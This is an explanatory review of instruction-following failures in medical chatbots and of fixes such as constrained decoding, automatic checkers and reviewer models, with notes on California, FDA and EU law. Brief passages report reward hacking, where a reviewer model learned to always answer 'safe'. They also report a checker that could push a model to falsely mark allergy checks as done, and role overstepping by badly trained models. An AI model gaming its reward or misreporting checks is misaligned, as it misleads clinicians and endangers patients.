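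The test may exaggerate how often real patients would get their way. The scripts don't adapt to the replies, so the patient keeps arguing even after an explanation that might have persuaded a real person. The judge also counted a reply as unsafe if it included cautions but still supported the belief. But some real patients would argue for longer than five messages. Two people checked the judge's labels on 100 conversations, and average agreement among the three was 92.5%. However, all 100 came from one model.

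### Does a ban on commentary silence warnings?

An instruction can also do harm by leaving a model no room to object. Pan and colleagues tested for this in their privacy audit. Each of the 81 requests asked for something that would breach confidentiality and told the model to output only copy-ready text, with no commentary or explanation. They included the output restriction to imitate busy workplaces, but it could have suppressed warnings the models would otherwise have given.

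Removing the ban on commentary lowered the average rate of privacy failures only from 86.46% to 84.00%, or about two requests out of 81 for each model. Most of the leaks would therefore have happened even if the models had been free to object. The explicit instruction to follow privacy law made a much larger difference.

The check covers only confidentiality, so the result may not apply to other warnings. Allowing a model to comment doesn't help if it hasn't detected the privacy problem. A ban on commentary could do more harm when the model has detected a dangerous dose, because the ban might suppress an important warning.

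### California's rules on role

California prohibits AI systems from passing themselves off as licensed clinicians. Older state laws against false medical titles explicitly covered only individuals and corporations, according to *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that became this law. The governor approved the bill in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) reproduces the final text.

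The law applies to companies that develop AI systems and to organisations that deploy them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025). Neither a system's advertising nor the text it generates may imply that a licensed person is providing the care or advice. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 4999.9*.

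If a California clinic's system prompt told its chatbot to call itself Nurse Ana, every reply that followed this instruction would probably break state law. The chatbot would be right to disobey the clinic and say it was an AI. The Medical Board of California (2026) advises consumers to file a complaint if a person or an AI system impersonates a health care provider.

The ban covers false impressions of holding a licence, so it wouldn't necessarily apply to a chatbot that openly calls itself an AI and then diagnoses a patient. A later bill by the same legislator would stop health facilities, clinics and group practices from letting AI independently perform clinical functions that legally require a licence, as the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) described it in August 2026.

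Another California rule can conflict with a word limit. According to the analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 1979*, clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must include a notice that AI wrote the message and explain how to reach a human provider. The correct Spanish reply to the clinic's patient tells her how to reach the nurse but doesn't say that AI wrote it. A clinic could have its software add the notice to every message so that the model doesn't have to fit it into its 75 words.

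### US federal and EU positions

The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is still deciding how to treat generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that devices using generative AI may carry risks that other software doesn't (FDA, 2026). The paper also states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. Comments closed on October 19, and patients, health care providers and companies submitted hundreds of them, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* No medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive, a trade news site.

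The FDA paper lists "unclear intended-use boundaries" as a risk, according to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Its approach to risk starts with what the AI function does and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. By both measures, an assistant that collects details for a nurse raises fairly little concern, while one that diagnoses patients raises much more. A chatbot that breaks its role constraint can go from collecting details to diagnosing within a conversation.

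The European Union also regulates medical software according to its intended purpose. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, this is the purpose the manufacturer states in the label, instructions and promotional material. Software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs an assessment by an independent body before it goes on sale. A general chatbot that its maker doesn't present as medical can fall outside these rules, even though people ask it medical questions.

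The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty applies whether or not the chatbot is a medical device, and the Act set August 2026 as its starting date. An operator in the EU therefore can't rely on a system prompt that tells a chatbot to pose as a human doctor, even if the chatbot follows it faithfully.

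## Why do these failures happen?

Several causes seem to contribute, with the strongest evidence for medical fine-tuning. In a 2026 experiment, it lowered scores on a general instruction-following test by 18 to 31 points in four of six models. Models also count words poorly, follow some instructions at the expense of others, and copy earlier replies that broke the rules. Researchers still disagree about whether long reasoning helps or hurts.

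### Counting words

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The sentence "Do not double your metformin." has five words, but a model might write it as eight tokens: *Do*, *not*, *double*, *your*, *met*, *form*, *in* and the full stop. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to calculate how likely each possible next token is, then adds one token. This process doesn't include a running word count, so the model has to estimate the length from the text itself. The number of tokens is a poor guide because a common word takes one token while a drug name may take three.

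A model also can't delete what it has written. A nurse who nears a word limit mid-sentence can cut an earlier sentence to make room, but a model that writes its answer directly, without a draft, must either stop mid-sentence or exceed the limit. To avoid both, it has to start concluding its answer well before the limit.

*Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) tested counting on its own by asking 11 models how many tokens were in sentences of one to ten words. The models were right at least 95% of the time for one or two words, but less than 20% of the time on average for ten. The question may have made the models look worse than they are, because the paper marked the English answers by the number of words, so a model that counted the full stop as a token would have been marked wrong.

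Models also struggle to write to a requested length. In *TASE* (2025), they produced the requested length less than 10% of the time when asked for more than 75 words. One model, however, stayed accurate up to about 250 words, so the weakness is probably not built into all language models. The test required a specific length, whereas most clinics set a maximum. A model that controls length poorly can still stay under a maximum by aiming well below it. The Chicago team's system couldn't do this because its prompt asked for 70 to 75 words.

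Poor counting can't fully explain these failures, even when the instruction requires a count. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) gave models the same exact-count requirement in different words. One version with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with a plain positive instruction. A clinic's versions might be "avoid any number of bullets other than three" and "use exactly three bullets". Negative wording alone doesn't explain the drop, because another version with "avoid" did about as well as the positive one, and a positive instruction that named the target later in the sentence lowered compliance by 18.2 points. Since the required count was always the same, the losses must have come from how the models processed the instruction.

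### Competing instructions

Each token a model writes depends on the system prompt, the user's message and the habits it acquired in training, and these can favour different words. If training rewarded thorough answers, the model will tend to add more advice, and a word limit at the top of the prompt may not stop it. NAVER's medical model, which was trained using the sum of its rubric points as the reward, had this habit.

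Researchers can test whether instructions compete by varying only the number of instructions in a prompt. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) started with 538 prompts of ten instructions each and removed instructions at random to make versions with eight, six, four and two. A program rejected contradictory combinations, such as a minimum number of paragraphs and a word limit too low to fill them. Without this check, some failures would occur only because the task was impossible.

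Instructions compete when the model follows each one less often when others are present. The share of fully compliant answers falls as instructions are added even if the instructions don't affect each other, so a drop in that share isn't enough to show competition.

Two or three instructions don't seem to compete much, judging by how often models follow each one. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on maths problems with one, two or three constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. As the number of constraints rose, the share of answers that met all of them fell, but the share of individual constraints met stayed level or increased.

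Instructions do compete when there are many more of them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier test of 20 models with between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring a particular keyword. The strongest models did about equally well up to a certain number of rules and then declined sharply, which means they became worse at following each rule. If a model kept following each rule 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would follow all of 10 rules 90% of the time and all of 100 rules 37% of the time, and its success rate would fall fastest over the first few rules.

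*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found a distinct drop in compliance in nearly all models above 15 constraints. Between 7 and 15, compliance varied with the particular constraints and how they interacted. Most models followed instructions at the start of a list more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral-8x7B did better on later ones.

The clinic's intake assistant has only about six instructions, so a conflict between two of them is more likely to cause failures than their number. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) supports this. It tested models that were given a persona and one to three constraints that a program could check. The persona mainly interfered with constraints that conflicted with what the role led the model to write, and did not make the model worse at formatting in general. A chatbot told to be a warm, experienced nurse may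 therefore still use the three required labels but exceed its 75-word limit.

Instructions can also interfere with the task itself. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) found that models solved fewer maths problems when the prompt included extra constraints. Rewording the problem to be equally long without constraints made almost no difference, so the constraints caused the drop rather than the prompt's length. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, 21 of the 23 models got fewer problems right when given constraints. If medicine is similar, a strict template could make a chatbot's advice less accurate, but none of these tests used medical questions.

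Some failures that look like neglect happen because the model breaks a rule while discussing it. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) classified 5,267 failures to write without a given letter. In 443 of GPT-5.2's 493 failures, the model replied that the task wasn't feasible, and its explanation contained the letter. In 46 of Claude 4.7 Opus's 146 failures, the model broke the rule by restating it. A clinic's chatbot that is told not to use the word "diagnosis" could likewise break that rule by repeating it.

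### Medical fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the answers in the training examples more likely. If every example is a medical question with an answer in one of a few layouts, the training doesn't penalise the model for getting worse at other layouts. Adjustments that improve its medical answers can then undo some of what it learned earlier. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

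To show that fine-tuning causes these failures, researchers have to test the same model before and after fine-tuning, with the same prompts. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (Lyu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares a medical model, GatorTronLlama, with the general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On IFEval, the test of checkable instructions by Zhou and colleagues, the medical model scored 22% and the general one 53%. This gap isn't evidence of forgetting, because GatorTronLlama's developers started from the version of Llama that Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions.

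*MeditronFO* fine-tuned six general models on about 534,000 medical questions, many of them multiple-choice, with answers written by another model. The table gives the percentage of IFEval prompts on which each model followed every instruction.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 70.1 | 38.6 |
| Apertus-70B | 63.4 | 42.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 74.7 | 54.7 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 59.2 | 41.6 |
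| EuroLLM-22B | 71.2 | 65.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 69.3 | 71.9 |

Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the last two changes could be due to chance. The other four are far too large to be. Since only the fine-tuning changed, it must have caused them.

Fine-tuning made Apertus-70B break more instructions in general, but it also made the model more reliable in a layout close to its training examples. One general knowledge test in the study accepts only answers written as "the answer is (X)". The scoring program couldn't read 13.8% of the model's answers before fine-tuning, compared with 5.3% afterwards. A developer who checked only exam questions would have concluded that the model's formatting had improved.

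The source of the training answers also mattered. The two Apertus models lost about a third less on IFEval when the researchers had a different model, Qwen3.8-27B, write the answers. Qwen's answers were longer than the originals, so the damage probably didn't come simply from training on long answers.

Medical training doesn't always weaken instruction-following. Google's MedGemma-27B scored 73.4 on IFEval, only slightly below the 74.7 scored by Gemma-3-27B, the general model it is based on. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on data that was 17% medical and 83% general. They tried nine different sets of general data, and the model's IFEval score was always between 80.4 and 82.7, compared with 81.0 before fine-tuning.

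Ding and Wang report no run on medical data alone, so it is unclear whether the general examples protected the model. Their training also used a very low learning rate, meaning that each step changed the parameters only slightly, and this might have been enough to protect the model by itself. That is less likely given the results in *MeditronFO*, where Gemma-3-27B lost 20 points at the same learning rate.

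Fine-tuning can even improve instruction-following if the model had little of it to begin with. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) studied medical models, including two fine-tuned from versions without instruction training. Removing the changes made by fine-tuning left models that followed instructions poorly. The paper also found that the parameters before and after fine-tuning were very similar, so the training had altered only a small part of what the model represents. "Overwriting" may therefore be too strong a word, though a small change in the parameters can still have a large effect on the answers.

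Role constraints depend on how readily a model refuses, and fine-tuning also affects this unevenly. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general counterpart, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. The paper suggests that training on clinical questions rewards compliance and may weaken refusals.

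Some methods of medical fine-tuning cause large losses in instruction following, while others cause none. In *MeditronFO*, only two of the six fine-tuned models lost points on HealthBench's criteria for instruction following, so a loss on IFEval's artificial instructions may not carry over fully to the requests that patients and clinicians make.

### Format Inertia

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to follow one instruction at the expense of another. *Format Inertia* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found this in models that interview patients before they see a doctor. The researchers had 40 doctors conduct about 8,000 interviews with a simulated patient, most of them short.

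They fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B, on three versions of this data: all 8,000 interviews, 1,000 with the same mix of lengths, and 1,000 balanced by length. To make the balanced set, they grouped the interviews by number of turns and drew the same number from each group, limited by the size of the smallest. Each fine-tuned model then interviewed 100 new simulated patients.

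Lim and colleagues scored every turn for format and usefulness. A program checked five format requirements, covering layout, language, forbidden words, the number of answer options, and sentence forms such as polite endings. A turn passed only if it met all five. To score usefulness, they used a model to judge whether the question drew out new information relevant to a diagnosis. On 240 samples, the model's scores correlated closely with those of two medical experts (0.81). The table gives the percentage of turns that passed.

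| Model | Fine-tuning data | Format | Useful question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 36.1 | 87.2 |
| | 1,000 mostly short | 96.0 | 82.4 |
| | 8,000 mostly short | 96.6 | 81.1 |
| | 1,000 balanced | 96.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 36.3 | 78.3 |
| | 1,000 mostly short | 92.2 | 74.6 |
| | 8,000 mostly short | 91.4 | 73.7 |
| | 1,000 balanced | 92.7 | 81.2 |

Training on mostly short interviews more than doubled format compliance but made the questions less useful, a decline that a clinic checking only the format would miss. In a 20-question interview, Gemma-3-4B would ask about 2.6 useless questions before training, 3.5 after training on 1,000 mostly short interviews, and 2.2 after training on the balanced set.

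The useless questions were largely repeats. In the paper's example, the model asks a patient the same question twice in a row. To measure repetition, Lim and colleagues compared each question with all the earlier ones. One of their measures, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of different words that two questions share by the number of different words in both together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

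By measures of both shared words and meaning, the models trained on mostly short interviews repeated themselves more and more as the interview went on, while the untrained models did not. Failures were also most common at the turn numbers that were rarest in the training data. The researchers compared meanings as well as words because two questions can share many words and still both be useful. For example, "Does the pain get worse at night?" and "Does the pain get worse after meals?" share five of their nine distinct words, for a similarity of 0.56.

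Lim and colleagues call this *Format Inertia*. They explain that the models were trained on too few long interviews to learn what to ask late in one, so they defaulted to a familiar kind of question. But models trained on the set of 8,000 did worse than those trained on the balanced set, even though the larger set included every interview in the balanced one. It had just as many long interviews, but far more short ones. The proportion of long interviews therefore seems to matter more than the number.

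The improvement could also have come from the difficulty of the cases. Long interviews tend to involve patients with more complicated problems, so balancing the lengths also gave the models more difficult cases to learn from. Researchers could separate the two effects by balancing the lengths while keeping the mix of conditions the same.

The pattern also appeared in larger versions of Gemma-3, though the loss was smaller. Training on mostly short interviews lowered the share of useful questions by 4.8 points in the 4B model, 3.7 in the 12B model and 3.1 in the 27B model. Training on the balanced set raised that share above its starting point in all three models.

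### Does long reasoning weaken obedience?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This could help them follow instructions, because they can restate the constraints and check a draft. It could also hurt, because thousands of tokens of reasoning may separate an instruction from the answer it applies to.

Fu and colleagues argue that reasoning makes models worse at following instructions. They gave each model 420 maths problems with constraints to follow, and even the best model, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints on only 51% of them. Compliance was lower when the reasoning was longer. That alone is weak evidence that reasoning causes the failures, because hard problems require more reasoning and the models also broke more constraints on hard problems.

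Their experiments are more convincing. In one, they added the word "Wait" each time a small model tried to stop reasoning, which made it continue. The more often they did this, the fewer constraints its answers met. In another, they trained the same model further with different limits on response length. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, it met all the constraints on 80 of the 420 problems, up from 72 before the training. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, it met them all on only 60, although its maths improved.

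Fu and colleagues also repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B then met all the constraints on 59% of problems, up from 44%, but solved 64% correctly, down from 70%. The rise in compliance fits the idea that a model follows an instruction less reliably when it is further from the answer. But seeing the constraints twice might have helped wherever the second copy was. Repeating them at the beginning would have separated the two effects.

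The medical results mostly favour reasoning. In the audit by Pan and colleagues, reasoning models broke instructions less often than the others, but the two groups were different models. MedMT-Bench is a better test because Yang and colleagues ran the same three open models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised their overall scores but not their scores for safety and role limits. All three also did better with reasoning on the 38 cases where earlier text in the conversation broke the system prompt's rules, though the numbers are small. Qwen3-8B passed 7 with reasoning and 5 without, Qwen3-32B passed 8 and 5, and GLM-4.5 passed 14 and 8. However, both Qwen models were slightly less likely to answer every request in a message with reasoning than without it.

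The effect of reasoning may depend on what the model does while reasoning and how long it takes, which would reconcile these findings. Working out which detail or rule applies to a patient's message is a reasoning task, so some reasoning should help. A long calculation has nothing to do with a ban on commas and only puts more text between the ban and the answer. The training experiment fits this explanation, since the model with the short limit became better at following instructions. So does *LIFEBench* (2025), which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could adjust the length of its answer while reasoning about a length instruction, but that this didn't work for long answers.

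No study from 2026 seems to have settled the question. The models that Fu and colleagues tested are small by current standards, and many were trained mainly for maths. Researchers could settle it by giving one current model the same medical prompts with no reasoning, a little reasoning and a lot, and using a program to check whether its answers meet the constraints.

### Copying earlier replies

A language model continues the text it receives, and in a conversation that text includes its own earlier replies, which are usually a good guide to what comes next. If the clinic's chatbot has sent four replies in Spanish with three labelled bullets, the fifth will probably look the same. But if the fourth reply was an English paragraph, the most recent example conflicts with the instruction to use Spanish bullets. The model may follow the example and write another English paragraph, which then becomes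 a second example that conflicts with the instruction.

This is the snowball effect that Yang and colleagues describe. MedMT-Bench doesn't show how strong the effect is, because it doesn't report results for the same conversations without the offending text. Some of the failures might have happened without that text.

Copying could also explain part of the decline in compliance over long conversations, which *Instruction Capacity* (2026) treats as established. Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule with probability $p$ after a reply that followed it, and with a higher probability $q$ after a reply that broke it. The share of replies that break the rule will rise until it reaches

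$$\frac{p}{1-q+p}.$$

With $p = 2\%$ and $q = 90\%$, the chatbot breaks the rule in 2% of first replies, 12% of tenth replies and eventually about 17% of replies. Without copying, $q$ would also be 2%, and the rate would stay at 2%. The system prompt has the same influence at every turn in this example, but someone who looked only at the averages might conclude that its influence gradually weakens.

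Researchers could distinguish copying from forgetting by taking a long conversation in which the chatbot broke a rule and replacing the reply that broke it with a correct one of the same length. If the chatbot's next reply followed the rule, copying was probably the cause. If it still broke the rule, the length of the conversation would be a more likely cause.

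## What reduces these failures?

Programs that check or enforce a format are the most reliable remedy for format failures. In a 2026 test, sending faulty answers back to the model with their specific errors identified raised compliance from 89% to 99%. Role violations and misread questions are harder to reduce because no program can recognise them all. People and review models can catch many of them, but they miss some and raise false alarms.

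### Constrained decoding

*Constrained decoding* stops a model from writing anything that would break a required structure. Suppose the clinic's software stores each medicine as a small JSON record:

`{"drug": "metformin", "dose_mg": 500, "times_per_day": 2}`

The clinic first writes a schema, a description of the structure that software can read. This schema requires three fields in this order, with text in the first and whole numbers in the other two. A program then controls what the model can write:

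1. Only an opening bracket can begin a valid record, so the program removes every other token, including the first word of "Sure, here it is".
2. After the bracket, the program allows only the field name "drug".
3. Between the quotation marks that follow, almost any text is legal, so the model writes freely until it closes them.
4. After "dose_mg" and its colon, the program allows only a number.
5. After the closing bracket, the model can only stop.

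Suppose the patient takes 500 mg, and each number is a single token. At step 4, the probabilities might change like this:

| Next token | Before | Legal? | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | Yes | 75% |
| 850 | 20% | Yes | 25% |
| A quotation mark, to begin "500 mg" | 15% | No | 0% |
| "unknown" | 5% | No | 0% |

The legal tokens had a total probability of $Z = 0.8$. The program divides each by this total so that they add up to 1 again, as Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, describe:

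$$P_{\text{new}}(t) = \frac{P(t)}{Z} \quad \text{for every legal token } t.$$

The model can only write a number in the dose field, but that number can still be wrong. The chance that it writes 850, a wrong dose, has risen from 20% to 25%. The clinic could tighten the schema to allow only the strengths in which the drug is sold. That would exclude 5,000 but not 850, which is a real tablet strength.

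The guarantee also fails if the answer reaches its maximum length before the final bracket. A schema can limit the length of a field, as in *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (2026), which allows 600 characters for the model's reasons. But when the field reaches its limit, the program can only force the closing quotation mark, even in mid-sentence.

Constrained decoding leaves people less to check. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* describes documents that explain cancer specialists' recommendations to patients. When the researchers put a template in the prompt, the model changed headings, added sections and left out mandatory fields. Constrained decoding kept the structure fixed, so clinicians had to review only the parts that vary.

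Enforcing a schema adds little time and can even save some. *Think Inside the JSON* (2025) mentions a slight delay and a more complex setup, while *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) found that constrained decoding can speed up generation by 50%. Large schemas cause more problems. In *ExtractBench* (2026), turning on the providers' own schema enforcement lowered the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%, partly because each provider supports only some features of the schema language.

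### Does enforcing a format make answers worse?

Nguyen and colleagues prove that removing illegal tokens can't make the correct answer less likely if the schema allows that answer and the prompt and prior reasoning stay the same. The new probability of the correct text is its old probability divided by $Z$ at each step, where $Z$ is the total probability of the legal tokens and is never more than 1.

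The medical evidence mostly agrees. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) had nine open models extract clinical terms from case reports and sort them into categories. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of terms a model found with the share of its answers that were correct. Enforcing the output format changed F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008 in seven models. The other two write out their reasoning first, and the enforced format restricted that text as well. The best score without fine-tuning was 0.337, so most of the models' errors were unrelated to format. After fine-tuning on the task, all but the smallest model scored at least 0.88.

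Asking a model for a format can reduce its accuracy more than enforcing the format does. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested models on maths, science and logic problems. Six open models lost an average of 3.9 points of accuracy when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON, and another 1.6 points when the format was enforced. Three recent commercial models lost almost nothing when asked for a format. However, one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, did much worse when formats other than JSON were enforced, so a clinic should test its own combination of model and format.

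Some small models lose far more accuracy. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B but by 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write calendar entries. All the entries were valid with or without enforcement, but enforcement reduced the share that were correct from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. A chatbot could get a dose wrong in the same way, and the software would accept it because the entry would still be valid.

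Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to differences in the prompt or output format. That doesn't obviously explain the calendar result, because both versions required the same entry. However, their proof treats only one exact text as correct. A schema could still cause an error by excluding another way of writing the entry that would have led the model to the right duration.

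The safest approach is to let the model answer freely and then convert the answer to the required format, which takes another call to the model. When Qwen3-32B had to write directly in LaTeX, a typesetting format, a model judge's rating of its writing fell by 6.8 points, compared with only 0.5 when it wrote freely first and then converted the text.

Valid records can also be incomplete. *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models, which were told to improve the wording of 70 hospital admission notes without adding, deleting or changing any clinical facts. With schema enforcement, all 630 outputs were valid, but the median share of a note's numbers that survived editing was 70% for Mistral-7B, 43% for Med42-8B and 33% for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B also kept fewer numbers with enforcement than without.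 Some of the changes may be harmless, such as writing "two" for "2", but losses this large suggest that the models deleted facts they had been told to keep.

### Automatic checks and specific feedback

A program can also check the finished answer and send it back to the model with a list of errors. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (Shen, 2026) tested this with three small open models and 320 invented clinical cases. Each model had to produce a record with correctly formatted diagnosis and billing codes, a dosage unit from a fixed list, and a standard abbreviation for how often to take the drug. The program named each faulty field and the rule it broke, and the model could try up to three times to correct the record.

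Compliance rose from 89.0% to 99.0% overall, and from 85.9% to 98.4% for the weakest model. Most records passed the first time, so the system averaged only 1.11 to 1.20 calls per case. The table combines the results for all three models.

| Retry | Faulty records | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| First | 106 | 77 (73%) |
| Second | 29 | 19 (66%) |
| Third | 10 | 0 |

The first retry worked much better here than in the 75-word study, where it fixed only about a quarter of the failures. The errors here were probably easier to correct. Many models had written "BD" for "twice a day" where the rules required "BID", or had put "CPT_" in front of a billing code. Fixing these takes one small change, which is simpler than choosing what to cut from a long answer.

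At least one of the ten remaining failures occurred because the schema's list of five permitted units didn't include mg/kg/hour, which the model had used. The checker exposed this problem. Constrained decoding with the same list would have hidden it by forcing the model to choose a wrong unit that passed the check.

The checker can also encourage false statements. It required "true" in two fields that record whether someone had checked for allergies and drug interactions. A model that wrote "false" because no one had checked would get an error message, and could clear it by changing the word to "true". A clinic's software should fill in such fields from a record of the actual check. Shen's checker also didn't verify that the codes existed or that the treatment was right.

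### LingSante MedGuard

A second model can review aspects of an answer that a program can't. LingSante MedGuard, from November 2026, receives an answer, its context (such as the conversation and the patient's records) and the criteria to apply. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" with a reason, and chooses "unsafe" if missing information leaves a serious safety concern unresolved. The operator's software then sends the answer, asks for a revision or refers it to a person.

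The developers trained seven larger models as teachers. One judges medical safety, compliance and ethics, and the other six specialise in skills such as applying rules, checking calculations and finding the sentence that causes a problem. The developers then trained a single smaller model to imitate the teachers' answers. Next, this model wrote its own answers and the teachers scored them token by token. Only the smaller model runs when a clinic uses the system.

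The test has 7,294 pairs of answers, each with one safe and one unsafe answer to the same question. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Reviewer | Overall | Compliance, HealthBench cases | Drug interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingSante MedGuard, 27B | 87.4 | 92.6 | 59.1 |
| LingSante MedGuard, 4B | 82.3 | 88.1 | 58.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.8 | 88.2 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.3 | 82.4 | 47.8 |
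| Qwen3.5-27B, the larger model's base | 78.7 | 84.5 | 49.6 |

The compliance results are the most relevant to role constraints because the compliance category includes role violations. But it also includes research rules and data handling, so the score of 92.6 doesn't measure role violations alone. Every reviewer did poorly on drug interactions, given that random guessing would score about 50.

The same team built the training data and the test, so the test may favour the team's model. But the 27B model still outscored its base model, 84 to 73, on cases adapted from another medical test.

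A reviewer is more useful if it can apply a clinic's own rules. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* tests this by showing the relevant rule to the model trained to apply rules. At the 4B size, that model's average F1 rose from 88.4 to 90.4, while the score of the base model, without this training, fell slightly from 79.9 to 79.5. Adding the ban on diagnosis to a small general model's prompt might therefore achieve little. The trained model also did better than the base model on compliance rules when the developers had left all compliance cases out of its training.

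The chatbot can use the reviewer's reason and the location of the error to revise its answer. For a missing warning, the location is the gap where the warning belongs, so "3.5" means between the third and fourth sentences. The F1 scores measure only detection, so they don't show how much the revised answers improve.

### Training on instructions that fit the answer

Developers usually create training examples by writing an instruction and having a model answer it. If the answer overlooks part of the instruction, a model trained on that example learns to overlook parts of instructions too. In *MedXIAOHE* (2026), which presents a medical model from ByteDance, the developers instead start with a good answer like one a clinician might write, then infer an instruction that it satisfies.

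Starting from the clinic's 33-word Spanish reply, they might infer the instruction "Answer in Spanish, in three labelled bullets and at most 40 words". The reply then follows the instruction because the instruction describes it. This should work best for format and length. It is less suited to bans. The reply also satisfies "don't mention surgery", but learning from that example wouldn't prepare a model for a patient who keeps asking about an operation.

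MedXIAOHE scored 63.75 on MedMT-Bench, compared with 51.30 for GPT-5.2, but ByteDance developed both the model and the test. MedXIAOHE scored about the same as GPT-5.2 on two general tests of instruction following, and lower than Gemini 3.0 Pro on one of them. These comparisons can't show how much the backward method contributed, because the developers changed many other things too.

### Rewards that a program can check

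In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a program can check a constraint, it can supply the score. For MedXIAOHE, one program compares answers with a reference text or pattern, and a model judge applies rubrics. The rubric score is then multiplied by factors for length and formatting. With invented numbers, a rubric score of 0.9 and a length multiplier of 0.8 would give 0.72. Breaking a critical safety rule cancels the whole reward, so high marks elsewhere cannot make up for it as they could under an ordinary rubric.

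The balance between rewards for correctness and format matters. LingSante's specialist model for checking medical claims got 1.1 points for a correct answer in a valid format, −0.15 for a wrong answer in a valid format and −0.75 for any answer in an invalid format. This means a correct answer in an invalid format scored lower than a wrong answer in a valid one. That makes sense when software can't read an invalid format, but a clinic whose nurse reads the replies would want the correct answer to score higher.

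Models can also learn to exploit a reward. When the LingSante team tried ordinary reinforcement learning on a mixture of its tasks, the 4B model learned to favour the answer "safe". Its overall score fell from 81.7 to 68.8, and its score on drug interactions fell from 57.2 to 14.6. Both versions started from the same model, so the comparison directly tests that training, though not format rewards in particular. Having the teachers score the answers instead raised the overall score slightly, to 82.3.

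The team also removed one kind of training data at a time. Without the examples on applying rules, the 4B model's compliance score fell from 91.0 to 89.2. This suggests that training on explicit rules helps a reviewer model, but the effect is small and may not carry over to a chatbot that has to follow the rules itself.

### Mixing in other data

Mixing general examples with medical ones is meant to prevent the forgetting that medical fine-tuning can cause. MedXIAOHE's developers kept some general data as they added medical reasoning, and brought general examples back in the last phase of reinforcement learning. Ding and Wang's results are consistent with a benefit but don't prove one. Balancing dialogue lengths also helped in interview training.

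The quality of the medical data may matter as much as its share of the training data. Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to rate 100,000 answers in a public set of medical training data, and it rated only 28% as relatively safe. Common faults included overconfident diagnosis and practising medicine without a licence, so a model trained on such answers could learn to overstep its role.

They then fine-tuned two 8B models on a weighted mixture of safer examples and unscreened ones:

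$$\text{loss} = \rho\,L_{\text{safe}} + (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{medical}}.$$

Each $L$ measures how poorly the model reproduces that set of answers. A higher $\rho$ gives the safer examples more influence, and varying it traded medical ability against safety. Clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the safer examples, and an algorithm selected more like them. For the two models, this method produced 4.64 and 3.00 percentage points more safe answers than the best alternative. The study didn't measure whether the models kept to a format.

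### Changing the prompt

The easiest remedy is to put the instructions in the system prompt instead of the user's message. Yang, Chen and colleagues ran the admission-note task with Llama-3-8B 700 times with the instructions in a separate system prompt and 700 times with them at the start of the user's message. Outputs were invalid in 1.7% of the system-prompt runs, compared with 7.9% of the user-message runs. The test covered only one small model.

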